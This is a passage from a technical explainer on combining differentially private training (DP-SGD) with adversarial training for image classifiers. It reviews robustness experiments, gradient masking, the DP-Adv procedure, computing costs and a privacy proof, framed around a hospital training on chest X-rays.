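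Boenisch and colleagues trained two small networks on MNIST, a version of LeNet and a design of their own, with various values of σ and C. They attacked 1,000 correctly classified test images in three ways:

- PGD with an ℓ∞ budget.
- The Carlini-Wagner attack, which uses gradients to search for the smallest alteration that changes the prediction. It has no fixed budget, so the measure of robustness is the size of alteration it needs.
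- The boundary attack, which needs only the predicted label. It starts from an image the model already misclassifies and takes random steps towards the original, keeping only steps after which the prediction is still wrong.

PGD's success rate against their own network with σ = 2 or 3 and C = 10 levelled off after about ten steps and never reached 100%, much as Tursynbek and colleagues had found. The boundary attack did better against these two models than against any others in the main experiment. The table gives the boundary attack's success rate at an ℓ2 budget of 1, followed by the ℓ2 size of the change that the Carlini-Wagner attack needed to fool the model every time.

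| Training | LeNet | Own network |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 27.5% / 1.21 | 19.1% / 1.20 |
| Clipping only (σ = 0, C = 10) | 41.2% / 1.12 | 17.0% / 1.38 |
| DP-SGD, σ = 2, C = 1 | 36.3% / 1.04 | 22.6% / 1.31 |
| DP-SGD, σ = 2, C = 10 | 65.2% / 0.63 | 98.3% / 0.29 |
| DP-SGD, σ = 3, C = 10 | 91.5% / 0.15 | 93.6% / 0.50 |

The two models with σ = 2 have the same ε because they differ only in C. Yet on Boenisch and colleagues' own network, the boundary attack succeeded 22.6% of the time at C = 1 and 98.3% at C = 10. The noise scales with C, so at the same learning rate, each step added ten times as much noise to the weights of the C = 10 model. Clipping at C = 10 without noise did little harm to that network, so the noise probably caused the difference.

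Results for the C = 1 models are more mixed. On LeNet they were somewhat easier to fool at a budget of 1. On the other network, the Carlini-Wagner attack needed larger alterations to fool them than to fool the ordinary model, and the boundary attack succeeded less often against them at an ℓ2 budget of 2 (72.4% versus 83.2%, for σ = 2). Boenisch and colleagues conclude that DP-SGD reduces robustness, which is true in most but not all of their settings.

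In the ordinary version of Boenisch and colleagues' network, gradients at the first fully connected layer ranged from about −10 to 10. In the private versions they ranged from −200 to 200, and more of them were exactly zero. The researchers could also produce gradient masking on purpose by choosing σ, C and the number of epochs. The Carlini-Wagner attack needed an alteration of 1.82 to fool one such model, with σ = 2, C = 7 and 20 epochs, so the model looked about 50% more robust than the ordinary one. But the boundary attack fooled it 82.7% of the time, compared with 19.1% for the ordinary model. Several of the Carlini-Wagner images for the masked model were entirely black, which suggests that the attack had found no subtle alteration and had erased the digit instead.

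A tester can detect gradient masking by checking whether attacks follow the expected pattern. Attacks with many steps should work better than those with one, and larger budgets should work better than smaller ones. An attack that uses gradients should beat one that doesn't, and an attack with no budget limit should always succeed. Adversarial examples made on the model itself should also work better than those made on a similar model. When Boenisch and colleagues tried examples made on other models, the models on which PGD had stopped making progress seemed the most vulnerable.

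### A theoretical case for harm

These experiments don't explain why noise in the weights should help an attacker. Xu and Chen (2026), in *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*, analyse a network simple enough to study mathematically. It has one trainable layer with m neurons for each of two classes, followed by a fixed layer that averages their outputs. Each input has two patches of d numbers, one containing a pattern typical of the class and the other only random noise.

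Let T be the number of training steps, σₙ the standard deviation of the privacy noise in each averaged gradient and σ₀ that of the initial weights. For an attacker with budget γ in the ℓp norm, Xu and Chen prove that with high probability

$$L_{\text{adv}} \le \bar{L} + O\!\left(\left[\frac{TC}{m} + \frac{\sqrt{Td}}{m}\,\sigma_n + \sqrt{d}\,\sigma_0\right]\gamma\, d^{\,1-1/p}\right)$$

Here $L_{\text{adv}}$ is the average loss on adversarial test inputs and $\bar L$ is a bound on the average loss on unaltered ones. This bound also gets worse as the noise grows relative to the strength of the class patterns.

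The middle term in the square brackets comes from the privacy noise. Each step adds fresh random noise to the weights, producing a random walk whose typical length after T steps in d dimensions is proportional to √(Td)·σₙ. Altering the input changes each neuron's input by the inner product of the alteration and the neuron's weights, so the same alteration can do more damage when the weight vectors are longer. At a fixed noise level, the term grows with √T. If the hospital fixes ε instead, σₙ must also grow with √T, so the term grows in proportion to T.

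The bound also fits the difference between C = 1 and C = 10. In DP-SGD, σₙ equals σC/b, so a smaller C reduces the first two terms in the brackets. But a smaller C also slows learning, which raises $\bar L$.

Xu and Chen assume that the class patterns are at right angles to one another and stronger than the random noise in the inputs, which must be at least as strong as the privacy noise. They also assume that the batch is a fixed share of the training set, the learning rate is small, and the model's loss on every test input stays above some positive constant. The larger problem is that their result is only an upper bound on adversarial loss. A rise in that bound is consistent with harm but doesn't prove it. Xu and Chen give a matching lower bound for the expected loss on unaltered inputs, but not for adversarial loss.

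Xu and Chen's experiments only partly fill the gap. On synthetic data, adversarial loss rose with the noise for some groups of inputs. On real images, at ε = 3 and an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, a privately trained network had a robust accuracy of 95% on MNIST and 3% on CIFAR-10. But they give no figures for a network trained without privacy, which might well do no better than 3% on CIFAR-10.

### Private models that resist attack

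*Differentially Private Optimizers Can Learn Adversarially Robust Models* (Bu and Zhang, 2022) provides the main contrary evidence. Bu and Zhang started with SimCLRv2, a large network that other researchers had pre-trained on ImageNet photographs without using the labels. They froze it and trained only a new last layer on CIFAR-10, so the privately trained part is a linear classifier on fixed features. Because they treated the pre-training images as public, only the CIFAR-10 images needed privacy protection.

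Bu and Zhang trained some models with the clipping norm and learning rate that earlier researchers had found best for clean accuracy. For the others, they searched for the values that gave the highest robust accuracy at a budget of 2/255. They used no adversarial training and attacked all the models with 20 steps of PGD. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with robustness-tuned models before the slash and accuracy-tuned models after it.

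| ℓ∞ budget | ε = 2 | ε = 8 | Not private |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 89.69 / 92.87 | 91.22 / 93.64 | 94.29 / 94.55 |
| 2/255 | 81.05 / 33.21 | 83.02 / 68.90 | 79.79 / 59.56 |
| 4/255 | 68.85 / 0.16 | 71.08 / 28.09 | 53.56 / 15.99 |
| 8/255 | 39.63 / 0.00 | 39.28 / 0.01 | 8.14 / 0.00 |

At ε = 2 and a budget of 4/255, one private model classified 68.85% of the altered images correctly and the other 0.16%. Their clean accuracies differed by only about three points, so a developer who looked only at clean accuracy would have chosen the model with no robustness. The robustness-tuned private model also beat the robustness-tuned ordinary one by 15 points. (Adding adversarial training raised the private model's figure further, to 75.56%.)

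That 15-point lead may overstate the private model's advantage, because Bu and Zhang tuned both models for a budget of 2/255. At that budget, the private model led by little more than one point, and its clean accuracy was nearly five points lower. An ordinary model tuned for a budget of 4/255 might have scored higher than 53.56%.

Bu and Zhang also offer a theory of why private training might help. Suppose that there are two equally common classes, and that each of an input's d coordinates comes from a normal distribution with mean μ for the positive class and −μ for the negative class. The standard deviation is s for the negative class and Ks for the positive class, with K > 1, so the positive class is more spread out and harder to classify. The classifier adds up the coordinates and an intercept b, and predicts "positive" if the total is above zero. Only b is trainable. With Φ as the cumulative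 distribution function of the standard normal distribution, the error rate under an ℓ∞ attack with budget γ is

$$R_\gamma(b) = \tfrac12\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{b - d(\mu-\gamma)}{\sqrt d\, s}\right) + \tfrac12\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac{b + d(\mu-\gamma)}{K\sqrt d\, s}\right)$$

The argument then runs as follows:

1. The most accurate boundary lies close to the compact negative class, because the positive class needs more room. With d = 2, μ = 1, s = 0.2 and K = 4, negative inputs add up to about −2 and positive ones to about 2. The best intercept for clean accuracy is 1.09, which puts the boundary at −1.09.
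2. This boundary is easy to attack. A budget of 0.5 lets an attacker add 1 to the sum, which moves a typical negative input from −2 to −1 and so across the boundary. The error rate rises from 0.2% to 33%.
3. The best intercept against this attacker is lower, at 0.41. The error rate under attack is then only 6%, and the clean error rate rises to 0.8%. In general, the best intercept falls steadily as the budget grows.
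4. Ordinary training won't stay at the lower intercept. Positive inputs are harder to classify and have larger gradients there, so together they push b back up towards 1.09.
5. Clipping with a small C makes all the gradients equally long. The positive records push b up and the negative ones pull it down with equal force, so training can settle below 1.09.

Any intercept below the most accurate one is the best for some budget, so a private classifier with such an intercept is the most robust linear classifier at that budget. Bu and Zhang also prove a result that holds under a mild condition on the data. If the private intercept lies between the most accurate one and the best one for a given γ, any linear classifier of this form with higher clean accuracy has lower robust accuracy at γ.

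The weak point is step 5. With the usual logistic loss, every positive record pushes b up and every negative one pulls it down, whatever the value of b. If clipping makes all the gradients equally long, they cancel at any intercept, not just at a robust one. The argument therefore shows that clipped training can stop at a robust intercept, but not that it will move toward one. In Bu and Zhang's simulation at ε = 15, the private intercept matched the best one for a budget of 0.075, which is small when the class means are 2 apart in each coordinate. The theory also needs one class to be more spread out than the other, and it leaves out the noise on the grounds that noise doesn't change the average gradient. This argument that clipping can help is compatible with Xu and Chen's argument that noise can hurt, since both can be true of the same training run.

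### What the disagreement turns on

Tuning accounts for much of the disagreement. When C is small enough to clip every gradient, the DP-SGD step becomes

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \frac{\eta C}{b}\left(\sum_i \frac{g_i}{\|g_i\|_2} + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)\right)$$

Only the product ηC then matters, and it sets the size of both the useful part of the step and the noise. Like C, η has no effect on ε. Bu and Zhang's accuracy-tuned private models used C = 0.1 and η = 4, a product of 0.4. For the robust model at ε = 2, their appendix lists two settings, with products of 0.25 and 0.016. Only the smaller fits their separate test of learning rates. In that test, a product of 0.016 gave 89.5% clean accuracy and 81.0% robust accuracy at 2/255, while 0.25 gave 92.5% and 58.3%. The robust model therefore seems to have taken steps about 25 times smaller than those of the accuracy-tuned models.

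With small steps, the privacy level hardly affected robust accuracy at 4/255, which was between 69% and 71% for every ε from 2 to 8. With large steps, stronger privacy reduced robust accuracy from 28% at ε = 8 to 10% at ε = 4 and 0.16% at ε = 2, as one would expect if large steps let the noise build up in the weights.

The learning rate also affects robustness when training is not private. In Bu and Zhang's non-private runs, raising it from 1/16 to 2 reduced robust accuracy at 2/255 from 80% to 42%, while clean accuracy stayed at about 94%. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports a related pattern in ordinary fine-tuning, where early steps improve both accuracy and robustness and later steps reduce robustness. Some of the apparent benefit of private training may therefore come from changing a good pre-trained network less, which a developer can do without DP-SGD.

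Pre-training also matters, but it isn't essential. Bu and Zhang trained a small network from scratch on Fashion-MNIST, using settings tuned for accuracy, and the private versions were more robust to PGD than the ordinary one. At 8/255, robust accuracy was 47% for the ordinary network and 55% for the private network with ε = 2. With the same approach on MNIST, the ordinary network was more robust at 8/255, but the ε = 8 network was more robust at 16/255.

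Pre-training also helps less when the private images look different from the public ones. Xu and Chen tested this by rotating the images used for private fine-tuning. The clean accuracy of a pre-trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 fell from 91% without rotation to 66% at 22.5 degrees and 43% at 45 degrees. Features learned from ImageNet photographs may suit CIFAR-10 much better than they suit chest X-rays.

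Bu and Zhang's experiment closest to the hospital's case used CelebA, a set of over 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces. They resized the images to 224 × 224 pixels and trained all layers of a pre-trained ResNet-18 to recognise whether the person was smiling. Under PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255, robust accuracy was 1.26% at ε = 2, 1.03% at ε = 8 and 1.19% without privacy. Every model failed almost completely, so the test can't show whether private training affects robustness, though Bu and Zhang read the results as a sign that private networks are about as robust as ordinary ones.

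Under a weaker attack, with an ℓ2 budget of 0.25, robust accuracy was 67% for the ordinary network, 57% at ε = 8 and 47% at ε = 2. The 20-point gap between the ordinary network and the ε = 2 network is larger than their 12-point gap in clean accuracy, so private training seemed to reduce robustness somewhat here. Bu and Zhang had not searched for robust settings on CelebA, and a better choice of C and η might have changed the result.

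The attacks behind all the favourable results may have been too weak. Bu and Zhang tried six attacks on their CIFAR-10 models, but all of them use gradients, and Boenisch and colleagues had shown that such attacks can fail against a fragile private model. The PGD step was also 0.1, over six times the budget of 4/255, so each step pushed every pixel with a nonzero gradient to the edge of its permitted range. Auto-PGD, which adjusts its own step size, gave the same 68.85%, so the large step probably didn't weaken the attack much. Gradient masking is also unlikely to explain the whole result, because the model's robust accuracy kept falling as the budget grew, to 1.2% at 16/255, whereas a masked model's accuracy would typically level off. But an attack without gradients would have been a better check. AutoAttack, which Torp and colleagues describe as the usual test today, includes one, a random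 search called Square. It counts an image as correctly classified only if the model still classifies it correctly under each of four different attacks.

Certified robustness avoids the problem, since a proof doesn't depend on how well an attack works. *Augment then Smooth* (2023) reports that DP-SGD alone does not give satisfactory certified robustness, even when training converges well. This shows that private training can't replace a defence against evasion, but not that it makes a model easier to fool than ordinary training would.

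A hospital that uses DP-SGD should therefore choose C and η based on both robust and clean accuracy, and measure robustness with at least one attack that needs no gradients. However, any tuning on the private X-rays leaks some additional information about them, as Demelius et al. (2025) stress in *Private and Fair Machine Learning*.

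## How are the two defences combined in one training loop?

The simplest way to combine the two defences is to run the evasion attack inside DP-SGD. At each step, the hospital alters every X-ray in the batch to fool the current network, then takes a private training step on the altered images. Bu, Li and Zhao described this procedure, called DP-Adv, in a 2021 ICLR submission, *Practical Adversarial Training with Differential Privacy for Deep Learning*. DP-Adv is simpler than StoBatch, an earlier method that adds noise to the training data. *Differentially Private and Adversarially Robust Machine Learning* (Thakkar, Zizzo and Maffeis, 2024) reproduces the algorithm.

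### DP-Adv step by step

Each step of DP-Adv goes as follows:

1. Sample a batch of X-rays at random.
2. For each X-ray $x_i$ in the batch, keep the weights $\theta_t$ fixed and search for an adversarial example $x_i'$ within the budget γ. This search uses ordinary gradients, without clipping or noise.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights at the altered image, using the true label: $g_i = \nabla_\theta L(\theta_t, x_i', y_i)$.
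4. Clip the gradients, add them up, add noise and update the weights.

Only steps 2 and 3 differ from DP-SGD. The privacy accounting stays the same, on the grounds that DP-SGD limits the length of per-record gradients but "does not limit how they are obtained" (NeurIPS 2019 meta-review).

Clipping always uses the ℓ2 norm, as Bu and Zhang point out, even if the attack has an ℓ∞ budget.

The printed algorithm assigns the adversarial example to the same variable as the original X-ray. If a program followed this literally and kept the change, the next attack on that X-ray would start from an altered image, and the alterations could eventually add up to more than γ. The program therefore needs to keep the originals and make a new adversarial example each time it samples a record.

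The printed update also divides by the actual number of records in the batch, as does the algorithm in *Augment then Smooth*. The original DP-SGD divides by the expected number, N·q, as *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (2026) notes. Random sampling gives the hospital 100 X-rays per batch on average, but some batches will have 93 and others 108. When the update divides by the actual count, adding one patient's image to a batch rescales everyone else's contribution and the noise. Dividing by 100 every time avoids this rescaling.

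Thakkar and colleagues used PGD for step 2. They took 10 steps of 2/255 with a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, 25 steps of 0.02 with a budget of 0.25 on MNIST, and 15 steps of 0.02 with a budget of 0.15 on Fashion-MNIST. In each case the steps add up to at least twice the budget, so a pixel could move from one end of its permitted range to the other.

### What clipping does to adversarial gradients

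Adversarial examples usually produce longer gradients than the original examples do, because the network is less confident in the true label on them. With two labels and cross-entropy loss, the gradient with respect to the network's output scores is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gives the true label. If an attack reduces p from 0.9 to 0.4, this part of the gradient becomes six times as long.

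Suppose a batch contains two X-rays, A and B, and C = 1. The table shows the length of each gradient before and after clipping.

| X-ray | Original image | Adversarial example |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 → 1 | 6 → 1 |
| B | 0.5 → 0.5 | 2 → 1 |

The attack doubles the length of A's gradient, but A's contribution after clipping stays the same. B's gradient becomes four times as long, but its contribution only doubles. A's adversarial gradient would count three times as much as B's without clipping, but clipping makes them count equally. This works against the purpose of adversarial training, which is to learn most from the images that fool the network most.

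Clipping can also change the direction of the update. If the two gradients are at right angles, clipping moves the sum of the adversarial gradients from 18 to 45 degrees away from A's gradient. On the original images, it moves the sum less, from 9 to 27 degrees. If the adversarial gradients point in opposite directions, their unclipped sum has length 4 and points in A's direction. After clipping, the two gradients cancel and the update contains only noise.

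The total signal does not have to shrink, though. If both gradients point the same way, the clipped sum has length 1.5 on the original images and 2 on the adversarial ones, with the same noise. The damage in this example comes from clipping, which removes the differences in length between the gradients, rather than from a weaker signal.

Raising C to 6 would restore those differences, but it would also make the noise six times as large. Relative to the noise, A's contribution would stay the same and B's would fall by two thirds. De, Berrada and colleagues (2022), in *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale*, describe this as a trade-off between bias (the distortion from clipping) and variance (the noise). They note that many small values of C work about equally well if the learning rate is adjusted to match, which suggests that reducing noise matters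 more than reducing distortion. Their evidence comes from unattacked images, where gradients are usually shorter. Bu and Zhang retuned C and the learning rate when they added adversarial training.

### Variants of the procedure

Step 2 can use any attack. The fast gradient sign method takes the least computation because it needs only one step, but a network trained on one-step examples may remain vulnerable to PGD, as Mądry and colleagues found for large perturbations.

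DP-Adv trains only on altered images, which can reduce clean accuracy. The hospital can instead use both versions of each X-ray and compute one gradient from a mixed loss:

$$g_i = \nabla_\theta\left[(1-\lambda)\,L(\theta_t, x_i, y_i) + \lambda\,L(\theta_t, x_i', y_i)\right]$$

Setting λ = 1 gives DP-Adv, and λ = 0 gives ordinary DP-SGD. The hospital has to combine the losses before clipping so that X-ray A contributes a single gradient of length at most 1. If the clean and adversarial versions went into the batch as separate records, A would contribute two such gradients, and their sum could have length 2, twice the limit that the noise is meant to hide.

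A TRADES-style loss also fits into this step. One version in *Augment then Smooth* penalizes the difference between the network's predictions on an image and on noisy copies of it.

The same approach works for any number of altered versions, or views. De and colleagues call it augmentation multiplicity. For M views of each record, the update is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \frac{\eta}{b}\left(\sum_i \mathrm{clip}_C\!\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\nabla_\theta L(\theta_t, x_i^{(j)}, y_i)\right) + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2C^2 I)\right)$$

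where $x_i^{(j)}$ is the j-th view of record i. The averaging happens inside the clipping function, so a record's total contribution has length at most C, however many views it has. If each view had its own clipped gradient in the sum, the privacy cost would grow with M.

De and colleagues used random crops and mirror images rather than adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8, using 16 views per image raised a large network's accuracy on held-out images from 71.2% to 78.4%. Using a single random view per image, as is standard in ordinary training, made private training worse. They think this is because random alterations make the gradients more variable, and averaging over several views reduces that variability before the privacy noise is added.

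*Augment then Smooth* applies the method to robustness. It averages the gradient at the original image with those at several altered copies, and including the original improved robust accuracy. The alterations can be random noise or adversarial. The adversarial attack searches for an alteration that raises the loss over many noisy copies of the image, because the finished classifier also predicts by voting over noisy copies. Most of the versions tested use random noise because the attack takes a lot of computation.

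### Computing cost

An attack with K steps adds K forward and K backward passes per image to the pass that computes the per-record gradient. A backward pass takes about twice as long as a forward pass, according to *Towards hyperparameter-free optimization with differential privacy* (2025). If a forward pass takes 1 unit of time, an ordinary training step takes about 3 and a ten-step attack adds about 30. The attack needs gradients only for the pixels, so skipping the weight gradients during the attack can save some of this time.

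DP-SGD is also slow by itself. *Towards Efficient and Scalable Implementation of Differentially Private Deep Learning* (Rodriguez Beltran, Tobaben and colleagues, 2024) compared ordinary PyTorch training with Opacus, a widely used PyTorch library for DP-SGD. Opacus took 2.6 to 3.2 times as long for vision transformers and 4 to 8 times as long for ResNets, with a greater slowdown for wide networks than for deep ones. On an A100 graphics card, most of the extra time in a training step was in the backward pass, which took 164 milliseconds in ordinary training and 681 in Opacus.

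Their timings allow a rough estimate for DP-Adv. The first two figures in the table are sums of the measured parts, and the others add attack steps to them.

| Training step | Milliseconds |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 283 |
| DP-SGD | 909 |
| Adversarial training, 10 attack steps | 2,733 |
| DP-Adv, 1 attack step | 1,154 |
| DP-Adv, 10 attack steps | 3,359 |
| DP-Adv, 10 attack steps with per-record gradients computed throughout | 8,740 |

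With ten attack steps, DP-Adv takes nearly 12 times as long as ordinary training but only about 23% longer than adversarial training without privacy. The attack takes up most of the time, and it doesn't need per-record gradients for the weights. Computing them during the attack would make DP-Adv 2.6 times slower.

Using several views of each image multiplies the computation again. In *Spectral Gradient Orthogonalization Improves Differentially Private Training at Scale* (2026), a DP-SGD step on a small network took 488 milliseconds with 2,048 images and one view of each, and 3,895 milliseconds with 4,096 images and four views of each. The second step processed eight times as many views and took about eight times as long. De and colleagues' best CIFAR-10 model trained from scratch used batches of 16,384 images with 32 views each, or about 524,000 views per update. Attacking each view with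 ten steps of PGD would add over five million forward and backward passes to every update.

DP-SGD also needs more memory, because its basic form stores a gradient for every record. For a vision transformer with 86.6 million weights, each gradient takes about 350 megabytes. Rodriguez Beltran and colleagues could fit 268 images at a time on the A100 in ordinary training but only 35 with Opacus. The attack adds little memory, since a gradient for the pixels of one 224 × 224 colour image takes about 0.6 megabytes.

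The hospital can still use large batches by splitting them into smaller groups. For each group, it generates adversarial examples and clips each example's gradient. It then sums the clipped gradients from all the groups, adds noise once, and updates the weights. All the attacks use the same weights because the update comes only after the last group. The privacy accounting doesn't change.

Ghost clipping saves memory by computing the length of each record's gradient without storing the gradient itself. It then weights each record's loss to have the same effect as clipping and runs a second backward pass. In Rodriguez Beltran and colleagues' test, this raised the number of images that fit in memory at once from 35 to 257 and roughly halved the extra time that private training takes. A related method, book-keeping, avoids the second pass but uses slightly more memory.

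### Awkward layers and libraries

Ghost clipping is inefficient for layers that process an image at many positions. It compares every position with every other one, so the computation it needs grows with the square of the number of positions, as *Efficient DP-SGD for LLMs with Randomized Clipping* (2026) shows for linear layers applied along a text. The first layer of a typical ResNet would process the hospital's X-rays at 112 × 112 positions. Comparing them all would require a table of about 157 million numbers per image, though the layer has only a few thousand weights. Mixed ghost clipping avoids this by using ordinary per-record gradients for such layers and ghost clipping for the later ones.

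Other layers need a replacement or special code. De and colleagues replaced batch normalisation with group normalisation, which treats each image separately. The library needs a rule for computing per-record gradients in each type of layer that has weights. *An Efficient Way to Compute Per Sample Gradients*, a post on PyTorch's developer forum, lists rules for linear, convolutional and embedding layers and for several kinds of normalisation. De and colleagues also found that weight standardisation, which rescales the weights of convolutional layers, improved private training slightly. But PrivateVision and FastDP, two libraries that offer ghost clipping, could not run Rodriguez Beltran and colleagues' ResNets because the networks used a custom weight-standardised convolutional layer.

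The attack creates another difficulty in Opacus. Opacus computes per-record gradients by attaching hooks to the network, small functions that run automatically during each pass. They save each layer's inputs on the forward pass and use them to compute the gradients on the backward pass. PGD's passes trigger these hooks too. Yuancheng_Xu, a PyTorch forum user attempting adversarial training, got an error after running several backward passes for one forward pass. According to the reply, the hook doesn't work correctly with more than one backward pass.

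The programmer can use Opacus's documented functions `disable_hooks` and `enable_hooks` to switch the hooks off during the attack and on again for the training gradient. She should also clear any weight gradients left over from the attack so they don't enter the private update. The setting `forbid_grad_accumulation` helps catch this mistake by making Opacus stop with an error on a second backward pass. Ghost clipping in Opacus uses the hooks on its first backward pass and switches them off for the second, according to PyTorch, so the attack has to finish before the first pass begins.

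JAX, another machine learning framework, compiles the program for a fixed batch size and may have to recompile it when the size changes. Random sampling changes the batch size at almost every step. Rodriguez Beltran and colleagues solved this by always processing full groups of images and discarding the gradients of any surplus images. Ordinary training in PyTorch processed only about 1.2 times as many images per second as their version, but they did not test it with adversarial training.

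## Does the privacy guarantee survive the adversarial examples?

The privacy guarantee survives if the program makes each adversarial example from only one training record, the current weights and fresh randomness. DP-Adv does this, so it has the same (ε, δ) guarantee as DP-SGD with the same noise multiplier, sampling probability and number of steps. The guarantee can fail if one record affects how the program alters another, or if the developers use the records in ways that the privacy accounting leaves out.

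Not everyone accepts that DP-Adv is as private as DP-SGD. Bu, Li and Zhao claimed that replacing each record with exactly one adversarial example doesn't affect privacy. Thakkar and colleagues reply that the method "lacks formal privacy guarantees", and they give three reasons for doubt:

- An ordinary, non-private optimizer makes the adversarial examples.
- The many altered versions of one record might leak more together than a single version would.
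- The training data change at every epoch, which may not fit the usual definition of differential privacy.

Anonymous reviewers of the ICLR submission had raised similar concerns, according to Thakkar and colleagues, who ran membership inference tests to see whether the concerns were justified. They accept that a firm conclusion would need a rigorous analysis.

### The proof

The proof below is reconstructed from standard results rather than taken from a paper on DP-Adv. The nearest published argument is in *Augment then Smooth*, which points out that a record's altered copies affect the weights only through their averaged gradient, so clipping that gradient is enough and the copies add no privacy loss.

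Let D be the hospital's dataset without the job applicant's X-ray, and let D′ be the same dataset with it. Suppose that training has reached the weights θₜ. For each image in the batch, the program draws a random starting point rᵢ, finds an adversarial example and clips the resulting gradient:

$$x_i' = \mathrm{Attack}(\theta_t, x_i, y_i, r_i), \qquad h_i = \mathrm{clip}_C\left(\nabla_\theta L(\theta_t, x_i', y_i)\right)$$

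The argument then has five steps:

1. For every patient except the applicant, $h_i$ depends only on θₜ, the patient's own image and label, and $r_i$. Adding the applicant's X-ray to the dataset changes none of these.
2. If the program samples the applicant's X-ray, it adds one more vector to the sum. Clipping limits this vector to length C, however strong the attack was.
3. The sum therefore changes by at most C, just as in DP-SGD. The same noise hides the change equally well, and random sampling helps by the same amount.
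4. Steps 1 to 3 hold for any fixed set of starting points. The starting points have the same distribution with or without the applicant's X-ray, so averaging both sides of the differential privacy inequality over them leaves ε and δ unchanged. Schuchardt, Stoian and colleagues (2024), in *Unified Mechanism-Specific Amplification by Subsampling and Group Privacy Amplification*, use a more general form of this fact, called joint convexity, to analyse random batches.
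5. The program computes the next weights from θₜ and the noisy sum alone, which is post-processing. The next attack uses the new weights. Composition allows this, because each private step may depend on the outputs of earlier ones.

The analysis can assume that both runs have reached the same θₜ, even though the applicant's X-ray influenced the earlier weights and, through them, the adversarial version of every other patient's image. The privacy analysis already accounts for that influence. As *The Last Iterate Advantage* (2024) explains, the standard analysis of DP-SGD assumes an attacker who sees the weights after every step. If she also has the other patients' X-rays, she can run PGD on them herself, so their adversarial examples give her no information about the applicant that she couldn't already get from the weights.

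The number of attack steps doesn't affect ε either. The hospital's DP-SGD run with ε ≈ 1.26 would have the same ε under DP-Adv, whether PGD takes ten steps per image or a hundred.

The two models can leak different amounts at the same ε, since ε is only an upper limit. Adversarial gradients are usually longer, so an X-ray whose ordinary gradient is shorter than C can contribute more under DP-Adv. The noise is the same, so the X-ray's presence in the training data may become easier to detect. The guarantee still holds because it is calculated for contributions of up to length C from every record, but the actual leakage under DP-Adv may be closer to the limit.

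### Why "post-processing" is the wrong name

Thakkar and colleagues say DP-Adv relies on the post-processing property, which they take to mean that pre-processing the data doesn't affect privacy. But that property covers only computations that don't use the original data again, and the attack in DP-Adv starts from the original X-rays.

Other kinds of pre-processing do weaken the privacy guarantee. *Provable Privacy with Non-Private Pre-Processing* (Hu, Sanyal and Schölkopf, 2024) gives the example of deduplication, which removes images that are too similar to others. Whether one patient's X-ray stays in the training set can then depend on whether another patient's is there. Filling in missing values with the dataset's average creates a similar dependence. The paper also cites a 2023 study by Debenedetti and colleagues in which a membership inference attack exploited deduplication and made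 the measured privacy parameter of DP-SGD more than five times worse.

Hu and colleagues measure the privacy risk from pre-processing by replacing one record and checking how many of the other pre-processed records change, and by how much. For example, replacing one X-ray would slightly change the average used to fill in every missing value. Treating all the affected records as a group is a simple way to get a valid guarantee, but the group can be as large as the dataset. Their own bounds are often much tighter because they also account for how much each record changes.

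By this measure, the attack in DP-Adv adds no privacy loss, because at fixed weights, replacing the applicant's X-ray changes only her own adversarial example. The attack is therefore a form of pre-processing, applied to each record separately at every training step.

The term "post-processing" is accurate for StoBatch, the older method that adds noise to the training data. StoBatch, introduced in *Scalable Differential Privacy with Certified Robustness in Adversarial Learning* (2019), first makes a noisy, private version of each image and then attacks that version, so making the adversarial examples discloses nothing more about the original images.

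### Replies to the three objections

The attack that generates the adversarial examples is not private, and it doesn't have to be. The examples are intermediate results, like the exact gradients that DP-SGD computes from the original records. Those gradients can reveal a great deal, so privacy comes from clipping them and adding noise before anything leaves the training step.

The hospital must therefore keep the adversarial examples secret. An X-ray that PGD has changed by at most 8 grey levels still looks like the patient's X-ray, so publishing a few examples to illustrate the training would reveal that those patients were in the dataset. Publishing the exact robust accuracy on the training images would also release information that the privacy accounting doesn't cover.

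Training on many altered versions of one record doesn't turn it into a group of records, because the patient has still contributed only one. Over 10,000 steps with a 1% sampling probability, DP-SGD and DP-Adv each use an X-ray about 100 times, and the privacy analysis accounts for every step. The privacy bound is the same whether these are 100 identical images or 100 different alterations, because the proof allows any contribution of length up to C at each step.

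The objection would be correct if the hospital instead made ten adversarial copies of each X-ray in advance, stored them as separate records and ran DP-SGD on the enlarged dataset. The accountant would then report the privacy guarantee for one copy, even though the dataset contains ten copies of the patient's X-ray. The table compares the options, assuming the accountant reports ε = 3 in each case.

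| How training uses one patient's X-ray | Largest contribution to one step | ε for the patient |
|---|---|---|
| One fresh adversarial example whenever the program samples the X-ray | C | 3 |
| Ten fresh versions, with their gradients averaged before clipping | C | 3 |
| Ten stored copies, sampled and clipped separately | 10C | 30 |

An ε of 30 is too large to give useful protection, and δ is even worse. If the accountant gives δ = 10⁻⁵ for one copy, the group privacy formula gives a δ far above 1 for all ten, which guarantees nothing. The hospital would have to start with a δ of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ for one copy to get 10⁻⁵ for all ten.

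These figures are pessimistic, because the ten copies will rarely appear in the same batch. If each copy has a 1% chance of selection, a batch contains two or more of them only 0.4% of the time. Schuchardt and colleagues derive better bounds by analysing the group and the sampling together. But the guarantee for a patient with ten separately clipped copies still has a larger ε than the guarantee for a patient with one. Averaging the copies' gradients before clipping avoids this problem.

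Thakkar and colleagues tested the group concern by attacking each CIFAR-10 image class separately. This test doesn't address the concern, which was about many versions of the same record, because a class consists of many different records.

**Generating new adversarial examples each epoch does not change the dataset.** In the definition of differential privacy, the dataset is the input to the whole training procedure, and the hospital's input is always the same original X-rays. DP-Adv computes a different function of them at each step because the weights have changed. DP-SGD does too, because its gradients also depend on the current weights, and adaptive composition covers both. The random crops and mirror images that De and colleagues used in private training also give the network different images each time without creating a new dataset in this sense.

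### When one record affects another's adversarial example

The first step of the proof fails if the adversarial version of one patient's X-ray depends directly on another patient's X-ray. Adding one patient's X-ray to the training data can then change many gradients at once, but the noise is only large enough to hide a change in one.

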